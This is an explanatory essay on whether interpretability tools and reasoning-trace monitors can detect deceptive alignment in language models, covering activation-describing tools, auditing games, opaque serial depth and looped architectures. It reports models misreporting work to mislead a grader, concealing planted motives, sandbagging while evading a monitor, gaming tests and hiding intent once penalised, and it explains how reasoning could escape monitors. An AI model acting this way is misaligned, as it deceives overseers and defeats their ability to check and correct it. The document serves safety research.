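The idea is that a description must contain a good deal of what was in the activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. To measure this, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the average. The tools scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

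This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False claims are a more serious problem. The descriptions often mention details that don't appear in the text the model was processing. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text. They couldn't check claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter to someone looking for a hidden objective.

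The tool has nevertheless found thoughts that the models didn't write down. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions of its activations referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader, but none of that reasoning appeared in the model's output.

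In another case, the tool's descriptions suggested a more innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to report the result of a calculation from software that testers had rigged to return 492. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the moment the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which traced the model's computation, supported part of this account by showing that the model relied on an answer it had worked out before the software replied.

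### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They took activations from 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would therefore flag about 5 per cent of responses, so the researchers used 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic as a baseline. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

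Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 per cent on problems from a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

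The researchers couldn't check directly what the model believed, so they tested whether the measurement changed when awareness of being tested should have changed. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in each, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the measurement rose and fell accordingly. These results are reasonable evidence that the tool detects something related to awareness, but they don't show that its percentages are accurate. On a test where Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the tool measured less awareness than appeared openly in the model's text, apparently because the 50 random points missed the relevant passages.

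If Astra resembles Opus 4.6 in this respect, removing the runs where Astra mentioned a test would leave many where it noticed the test without saying so. It may not, because the two models come from different companies and were trained differently. But the Opus result shows that a trace that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

The tool can also help test whether a thought affects behaviour. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description of an activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations.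 The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random change of the same kind.

This is closer to evidence about an objective than a description alone is, because changing what the model represented about the reward changed what it did. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. That makes it a poor model for an objective that a system pursues across many situations.

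### An audit with a known answer

To test whether a tool can uncover a lasting objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025 for an auditing game. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as scoring responses lower when they tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the developers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why. An auditor wins by discovering the common cause of these habits, which is that the model has learned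 that they exploit errors in reward models. Finding a single habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, does not count as a win.

Earlier automated auditors could win with a sparse autoencoder, but only when the developers had trained it on data that included the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The auditors may have been using it to search for incriminating text. This would help little with a real model if nobody knew which documents had caused the problem, or if no particular documents had caused it.

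Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version in which the auditor, a Claude model, could question the target and read descriptions of its activations but had no access to its training data. They also left the invented documents out of the description tool's training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that referred to this as a known reward model bias.

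The result is an advance because the auditor read the target's activations and found a motive that the target had learned to conceal. The descriptions sometimes referred to biases in reward models even when the prompt was unrelated to any particular habit. A thought that recurs across unrelated prompts is better evidence of a lasting disposition than one that appears in a single episode.

However, the researchers had some advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They read activations from a layer just below the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward model biases. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions often included individual habits but not the motive that connected them. They also knew that the target model had one hidden motive, and they had a reference answer for grading the reports.

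Passing an audit with a 15 per cent success rate is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden motive, and their audit would find it 15 per cent of the time if it existed and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6 per cent. Repeating the audit might not help much, because ten audits of the wrong layer could all miss the same motive.

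The game is also indirectly relevant to the first task. An agent learns during training what earns reward, so its activations may reveal preferences in the reward model that nobody has noticed. But an agent's beliefs about its reward model can be false, and the target in this game had learned its beliefs from a study that never took place. Developers would therefore have to test for these preferences. They could do this by varying reports, as they would to test for confident phrasing.

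### Tools that read activations against tools that ask questions

The auditing game has only one target model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing tools more broadly. They made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

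An automated investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool, which didn't read activations, had a second model write many varied openings, let the target model continue them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator the results.

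Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from conversations, they changed it by about one percentage point. A technique that pushed activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped on easier models often made the investigator perform worse.

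Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. The comparison didn't include Anthropic's describing tool, which came out three months later.

Even 58 per cent would be hard to achieve outside the benchmark. The investigator could make ten guesses, and a grader that knew the answer picked out the correct one. A company auditing its sales assistant without such a grader would have to test all ten. Many of the planted behaviours also appear often in ordinary use, whereas a deceptively aligned assistant would avoid showing its objective while it expected scrutiny.

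### Thoughts that a model is ready to report

Another Anthropic project from July 2026 may help explain which parts of an objective such tools could find. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues compare language models to a theory of the human brain in which most mental processing is automatic and a small part enters a "global workspace", where a person can report it and reason with it.

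Researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in a language model. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how activations affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call these representations the J-space. When "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

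The J-space also seems to affect what the model does. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar mostly don't involve the J-space.

Deceptive alignment takes some deliberate thought, since the model has to decide to go along with its trainers for now. If such thoughts pass through the J-space, a tool could find them even if the model never writes them down. This is an inference from the findings, though, and testing it would require a model with a planted objective.

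A simpler bias might never enter the J-space. An assistant could favour one supplier as automatically as it uses correct grammar, choosing slightly warmer words for that supplier without representing the preference as something it could report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern about their own tool, which can only describe what a model is able to put into words. In their example, a model with a hidden trigger for some behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, although other methods can detect it. Such a bias would not by itself make the assistant deceptively aligned, but it would still be part of what the assistant had learned to pursue, and a tool that detects only reportable thoughts could miss it.

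### Can any tool rule deception out?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) why he no longer thinks that looking inside models is a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. The argument for his earlier view was that a sophisticated deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want to hear, but faking its internal reasoning seems much harder.

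Nanda accepts that behaviour is an unreliable guide to a model's objective, but objects that people have held interpretability to a lower standard. Its best tools make errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. These problems would remain even if models never tried to disguise their thoughts. Proving that something is absent is harder still. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception must ask, in Nanda's words, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He doubts that understanding 90 or even 99 per cent of a network would be enough to rule deception out.

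Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is thinking mainly of systems far more capable than people. He says he isn't very confident in a forecast about decades of research, especially if AI systems do much of it. He still wants interpretability to be one of a range of safeguards, because it may catch failures that other methods miss.

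One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could build a system from that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50 per cent of the small pieces of a network they address. Nanda added that a supposed explanation can include parts of the network's behaviour that nobody has really understood. He agreed that the idea might help if those problems were solved, but explaining 50 per cent of a small piece is still very far from explaining 99.9 per cent of a whole model.

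Another reply is that interpretability only has to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one generation of models to the next, because a model that is already close to aligned might help researchers align its successor, while a deceptive one would protect its own objective. This lower standard is more realistic, since the tests of evaluation awareness suggest that a tool can detect differences between conditions even if its absolute numbers are unreliable. But a falling measurement is reassuring only if the tool works equally well on each generation. If the newer model is better at hiding its objective, measured deception could fall while actual deception rises.

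The strongest reply is that when companies train a model to appear friendly, the training acts on its outputs, so its internal states may remain more reliable than its answers. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, only internal evidence could distinguish them. Nanda agreed in principle that outputs come under this pressure, though he thinks some methods based on outputs could still work.

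*AuditBench* offers a partial test, because its researchers trained the models to conceal something in their answers. If the argument is right, tools that read activations should have gained an advantage as that training got stronger, but their benefit shrank or disappeared. This result counts against the tools of early 2026 more than against the argument. The auditing game supports the argument, since the new tool found a concealed motive that questioning alone almost never found.

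Since then, probes have impressed Nanda more than any other tool. He told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about global problems, that he had become "a big convert" to these simple classifiers. But when a reader of his post mentioned a probe that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, he replied that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99 per cent on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. A probe learns from examples of deception that researchers already have, and an unfamiliar kind may look different inside the network. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's move away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods that they can test on practical tasks.

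None of these tools can yet verify myopia, or any other property that would rule out deception. Anthropic's tool comes closest to showing what a model has learned to pursue, but it usually failed to find an objective that its developers had planted. Nanda doubts that a better tool will change this soon. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* reproduces comments in which he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either.

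## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A model can leave any single thought out of its trace, but it can reason through only a limited number of dependent steps without writing something down. Once a chain of such steps has used all the network's layers, the model must write a token to continue it. How much protection this limit gives depends on how much a model can do within it, and tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this amount has grown a great deal.

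### Why long chains pass through text

Suppose the sales assistant has 64 layers, and call one layer's work on one token a layer-step. Each token takes 64 layer-steps, one after another, so a trace of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 64,000 layer-steps. The assistant can't complete a chain that long without writing any of it down.

Some unwritten information passes from one token to the next, because the network stores each token's activations and higher layers can look them up later. Suppose that while reading the spreadsheet, the assistant works out at layer 20 that one supplier's figure is wrong. Even if the assistant never mentions this, layers 21 to 64 can use the conclusion at every later token, but layers 1 to 20 can't. Each further step of reasoning moves up at least one layer, so the reasoning reaches layer 64 after at most 44 more steps, and only a written token can bring the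 result back to layer 1. Any chain of more than 64 sequential steps therefore goes through text somewhere, however many tokens the assistant writes.

Text also carries much less information per token than the model's activations do. If the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, one token can carry at most 17 bits, since 2^17 = 131,072. The activations at one layer for the same token might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. To continue a long calculation, the assistant has to reduce its results to something as short as a regional total.

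Korbak and colleagues build on this limit to define the externalized reasoning property, which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the design of the network, but whether people can understand the writing depends on training and could change. Models first learn from human writing, so they tend to use words as people do, but nothing in the design prevents them from giving words other meanings.

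Even if both halves of the property hold, the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. The assistant might have to write down each region's total before it can rank the regions, but it could decide in a single pass to prefer a ranking that makes one supplier look good. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues say the property doesn't guarantee monitorability.

### Needing to write and tending to write

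Models often write down reasoning they could do internally. Korbak and colleagues call this habit a propensity to think out loud, and distinguish it from the need to write that comes from having a limited number of layers. Some models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating, although the cheating may not have required enough reasoning for them to need the trace. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of monitoring's success came from necessity and how much from habit. The difference matters because a habit can change. A penalty for long traces might teach a model to skip steps, and a model might write less if it has learned that its trace is monitored.

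A later experiment by OpenAI shows how easily a model can stop writing out its reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target in a cybersecurity test, and a monitor that read only the trace detected every successful attack. OpenAI then ran a version of the test in which it told Astra that such a monitor was present but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote substantially less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful attacks came with no trace at all, so Astra had evidently been writing reasoning that it didn't need.

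These attacks still took several steps, and Astra could read its own tool calls and their results as it went. A model can use that text as working memory in place of the trace. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions detected every attack.

The effect of needing to write out reasoning is easier to see when a model has nowhere else to put its working. OpenAI tested whether models could secretly solve hard mathematics problems while programming. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol evaded the monitor, and Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve openly.

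### Counting the steps between readable points

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of the limit, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. An attention layer, which looks up information from earlier tokens, does more than a layer that only multiplies and adds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind) therefore uses circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation.

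You could rebuild the network as a circuit of simple parts, most of which combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them. Parts that don't depend on each other can work at the same time. The depth of this circuit is the number of parts on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes a depth of two, because you can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Adding 1,024 numbers the same way takes a depth of ten.

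Many different circuits can do the same job, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = the smallest possible longest path, among all circuits of reasonable size that compute f

Without the restriction on size, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a fairly shallow circuit, so the measure wouldn't reflect how much work it takes to compute the function.

To get from depth to opaque serial depth, the researchers mark certain points in the computation as readable, such as the tokens that a model writes. For each readable point u, they take the function f_u that computes it from the readable points before it. Then

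opaque serial depth = the largest value of depth(f_u), among all readable points u

A model that writes a million tokens can have the same opaque serial depth as one that writes a hundred, because the count of serial steps restarts with each token.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds by measuring the depth of one circuit that performs the network's computation. For Google's Gemma 3 models, each processing the longest text it can handle, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20 steps.

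In other designs, the length of the text matters much more. A recurrent network, an older type of language model, passes activations directly from each token to the next, so its opaque depth can grow in proportion to T instead of log₂ T. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises log₂ T from 10 to 17 but multiplies T by 128. If a model can save activations in a permanent memory and read them back later, its opaque depth has no upper limit, because any amount of unwritten computation might have gone into what it saved.

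Theory gives a reason to expect shallow networks to struggle with planning. If widely believed conjectures hold, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with problem size can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time, including a standard mathematical form of planning. But this result concerns problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a plan to slant one sales report is too long for a particular network to work out.

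### Deciding what counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can use what appears at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimised the model for, since a model that learned to imitate human writing will probably use words in their usual sense.

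Redwood Research developed the second idea into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. A point is readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. The developers must also not have added tokens that have no meaning to humans, or altered the model to treat ordinary tokens as a code for something else, such as its own activations. Redwood calls the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

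For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

Here h is the number of activations per token at each layer, T is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 64 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 64 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 5,248. The same approximation gives a rough idea of how other versions of the sales assistant would compare:

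| Design | Layer-steps without readable text | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once per token | 64 | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, run twice per token | 64 | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, run eight times per token | 256 | 20,992 |
| 64 layers, feeding activations back 1,000 times before writing | 64,000 | 5,248,000 |

According to Redwood, no openly available model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and the depth of such models has hardly grown in recent years. Developers have instead given models more computation by letting them write longer traces. Redwood doesn't know the depths of closed models, but would be surprised if any exceeded twice that figure.

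The rule is deliberately generous. It counts a trace as readable even if later training has garbled it, so a low NLS depth doesn't show that anyone can follow the reasoning. A high depth can also mislead. Redwood attributes the high figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to long sequences of very small calculations, and considers this a flaw in its own definition. It finds the high figure for another, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning.

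### Running the same layers more than once

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", or looping. A looped transformer sends a token through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. Raschka, who writes about how to build language models, explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available model. A token goes through the model's 22 layers, and the output then goes through all 22 again. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers, but the model has to store the weights of only 22.

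Each extra pass through a model's layers raises the limit on unwritten reasoning, but looping alone doesn't remove it. If the sales assistant had 32 layers and ran them twice, it would take 64 layer-steps per token, and any longer chain of steps would still have to go through text. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third brought only small gains and slowed training. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layer-steps.

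An experimental model from 2025 has two initial layers, four layers that run in a loop, and two final layers. Whoever runs it can choose the number of loops. With 64 loops, a token passes through a layer 260 times (2 + 4 × 64 + 2). The model's scores on a test of everyday common sense mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores in mathematics and programming benefited from more.

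In a statement reproduced by Raschka, Pachocki responded to the report about Astra by saying that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

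Kahn presents the looped design as fact. Raschka, who wrote after the release, considers it highly likely but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. He points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many passes Astra makes or exactly what its figure for depth includes. It also hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into a number.

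The factor of two may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Redwood estimates that doubling a model's depth through looping would equal years of growth under the current approach. And the number of passes is much easier to change than the number of layers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops but be running it with only a few. The company could then raise the number under pressure from a competitor.

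Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris also feared that OpenAI would start a race to build ever deeper looped models. Several of the experts whom Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He called for an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", and a measure such as NLS depth could help define that standard. Redwood has proposed that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning and communication their designs allow.

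It is still unclear whether looping is related to Astra's less informative traces. Redwood says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Raschka suspects that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs less text to correct them. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier OpenAI model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance, but few people would call Sol much harder to interpret for that reason.

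OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its trace. This doesn't explain why Astra can do more without a trace, though OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together. Pachocki has said more broadly that monitorability is declining for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

### When stored activations open a way back

The limit on a looped model also depends on how it stores its activations. Nanbeige has a separate store for each pass, so its two passes through 22 layers need as much storage as 44 layers would. A developer could save memory by having both passes share one store. If the second pass only reuses what the first one saved, the limit doesn't change. But if the second pass overwrites the store, the first pass on each token can use the second pass's results from the previous token. Information then moves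 from a late stage of the computation to an early one without anyone being able to read it.

Suppose the assistant with 32 layers works this way. A chain of reasoning can go through one token's layers, enter the early pass on the next token through the shared store, and repeat the process. Each extra token adds 32 layer-steps to the unwritten chain, so over 1,000 tokens it could reach about 32,000 steps instead of stopping at 64. The assistant would still have to write 1,000 tokens, but they could be an innocent summary of the sales figures, because the reasoning wouldn't depend on them. It would never run its layers more than twice per token, so a small number of loops doesn't guarantee a low limit on unwritten reasoning.

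The experimental model from 2025 has an option that shares storage across loops in this way. Nothing public shows that Astra does this, and OpenAI hasn't said whether its depth figure covers one token or everything the model writes in a session. The definitions of opaque serial depth would count the whole unwritten path, so a figure calculated under Redwood's rule would settle the question.

When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing storage between passes, the model needed half as much storage for activations but performed worse, and they released the version with separate stores. Sharing also makes a very long unwritten chain possible, but it doesn't teach the model to use it, and a model might use the extra route for little more than keeping track of grammar.

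Some designs deliberately let a model carry unwritten computation from one token to the next. In the "full-bandwidth transformer" that Raschka describes, each new token's computation starts from the word just written combined with the previous token's final activations. With this design, the 64-layer assistant could run an unwritten chain of up to 64,000 layer-steps over 1,000 tokens. In an experiment with a fairly small model, the design shortened traces on a set of mathematics problems while maintaining or improving accuracy. The shortening disappeared after the developers trained the model to follow instructions, so it is too early to say how the design would affect a leading model's traces.

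### What models achieve without a trace

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, but a model may use only a small part of that depth. Testers find out what a model can actually do by turning off its reasoning trace and asking for an immediate answer. They have to choose the task carefully, because a model without a trace may reason in its answer or in a tool call instead. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its reasoning trace disabled, could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer this setting to customers.

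AISI measured the change with a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. On competition mathematics without a reasoning trace, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The increase is about 8.6-fold, which OpenAI describes as roughly an order of magnitude. AISI warned that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

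*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a similar estimate from a broader set of tasks. It puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the set. The same team had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons without a trace could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and had not expected them to reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

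Subramani wrote in a LessWrong post about his own tests that earlier models had horizons of only two to three minutes, and that the figure had doubled about once a year. At that pace, an increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, which is slightly more than three doublings, would have taken about three years. Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, so he wrote new questions that require several facts in a row, told the model to answer at once, and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens.

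One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the person after whom a certain city's airport is named, and Subramani made the city harder and harder to identify:

| How the question identified the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
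| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Each line adds at least one fact that the model has to find before it can look for the next. Astra can follow longer chains than Sol, but both become less accurate as the chain gets longer. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on each of his 24 questions. Both models scored zero when he asked them to decode a message from one worked example.

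These tests are informal, and a model might sometimes guess the final answer without finding every fact in between, but they help to interpret the 30-minute figure. Subramani thinks that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer any of the ordinary questions in less than two minutes, yet Astra often got the longest ones wrong. A problem that takes a mathematician half an hour doesn't necessarily require a long chain of steps from a network, which may recognise the type of problem or try several approaches at once. So the figure doesn't show that Astra can do half an hour of human planning without writing it down.

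The results also show that depth is a poor guide to how much ability has changed. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, then a fairly small difference in depth accompanied a large rise in what the model could do without a reasoning trace. Developers therefore can't tell what a model will be able to do just by calculating depth from its design. Redwood recommends tracking depth alongside monitorability and ability without a reasoning trace.

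Looping might help more than the number of layer-steps suggests. Suppose the fact about the airport's name is available at layer 10, but the network identifies the city only at layer 25. An ordinary network has already passed the layer it needs, whereas a looped one returns to layer 10 on its next pass, after it has identified the city. Subramani proposes this kind of explanation for Astra's results. Research that Raschka describes gives it some support. With the same number of weights, looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics. These findings don't show that this happens in Astra.

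### How much fits into a short chain

A limit on depth doesn't limit how much information a model can process. Ten rounds of pairwise addition can total 1,024 invoices, and a single pass can make a very large number of comparisons in parallel. The assistant could simultaneously identify the favoured supplier, detect that the manager is in a hurry and find that two offers are nearly equal. Combining those observations into a recommendation might take only a few more steps.

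A learned disposition can take even less computation. The weights stay the same from one token to the next, so if they contain a preference for one supplier, it is available in every pass. The model doesn't have to carry it between tokens, through text or otherwise. The assistant could write a 500-token report and choose slightly warmer words whenever that supplier came up, without any chain of reasoning connecting those choices.

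The process that created the preference may have been much longer. Training can turn the result of many steps into something a model does at once, as when distillation replaces a tree of questions with a single answer. Redwood deliberately leaves the training process out of its measure, and warns that a shallow model may inherit dangers from a deeper one whose outputs it trained on. A low NLS depth limits what a model can work out silently while it writes a report, but not what it learned before it started.

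Choosing to do badly on a test may also take very little reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the right answer and then give a different one. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the traces caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. This shows that a model can carry out a simple deception while leaving little sign of it in its trace, but because OpenAI asked for the behaviour, it isn't evidence that Astra tends to do this.

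Subramani guesses that simple underperformance of this kind needs between zero and three steps of the sort in his questions. He thinks fooling testers who use many detection methods would take considerably more, and escaping from a company's control would take a great many. He says he doesn't know how to do either, so he can't estimate the number of steps precisely. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought it likely that many of the most severe harms require planning, but they expected more exceptions as people trust AI systems with decisions where a single bad action can do serious damage.

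Deceptive alignment may fall somewhere between a simple choice and a long plan. When an assistant first works out that it should write fair reports until training ends, it might have to reason about its own objective, its trainers and what they will do later. That reasoning could well be too long for a single pass. Once it has the strategy, it may only need to judge whether this could be a test and, if so, write a fair report. Anthropic has already found signs of models making this judgement without writing it down, using a tool that describes their activations. If training turned the whole strategy into a habit, the long reasoning behind it might have appeared only in a few early traces.

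## Can findings from the trace be fed back into training?

If an assistant's traces reveal a plan to write fair reports until training ends, its developers will want to train the plan away. Hubinger's proposals depended on this kind of correction, since in relaxed adversarial training the model is trained to lower the overseer's estimate of danger. But laboratories that rely on reasoning traces mostly try to keep the monitor's findings out of the reward, because they fear that training against the trace would remove evidence of the behaviour without stopping it.

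### What a penalty on bad thoughts rewards

Suppose the sales assistant writes 100 reports in one round of training. Twelve of them slant the figures towards one supplier, and the reward model mistakenly gives these 9 points and the fair ones 7. In ten of the twelve, the assistant writes its plan in the trace. The developers add a monitor that reads the traces and deducts 5 points whenever it finds such a plan. The average score is now 6.74, and reinforcement learning makes runs that score above the average more likely and runs below it less likely:

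| Kind of run | Number | Score after the penalty | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted, plan in the trace | 10 | 4 | −2.74 |
| Slanted, nothing in the trace | 2 | 9 | +2.26 |
| Fair | 88 | 7 | +0.26 |

The penalty applies to the written plan, so an assistant can avoid it either by reporting fairly or by slanting the report without writing the plan down. At the start, the monitor catches the ten slanted reports out of twelve that come with a written plan. The total number of slanted reports falls at first, because those with a written plan decrease by more than those without one increase. Once the written plans are gone, slanting without one still earns 2 points more than fairness, so further training makes it more common, and the monitor catches none of these reports.

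The reward model's mistake causes this result. If fair reports scored higher than slanted ones, training would discourage slanting with or without the monitor. But developers want a monitor because they expect the reward to have mistakes they haven't found. The penalty might also work if the assistant couldn't slant a report without writing out a plan, though it could then learn to describe the plan in more innocent terms.

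OpenAI tested such a penalty in 2025, in research by Baker and colleagues presented in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. A reasoning model being trained to write code sometimes made the automated tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read its traces caught this far more reliably than one that saw only its actions, because the model often stated its intention in the traces. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a modest amount of training improved the model's behaviour. With more training, the model learned to hide its intention and still cheated at a significant rate. This is what Hubinger had called an obfuscated model, except that the change here is in the text rather than the network's internals.

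### Keeping traces away from graders

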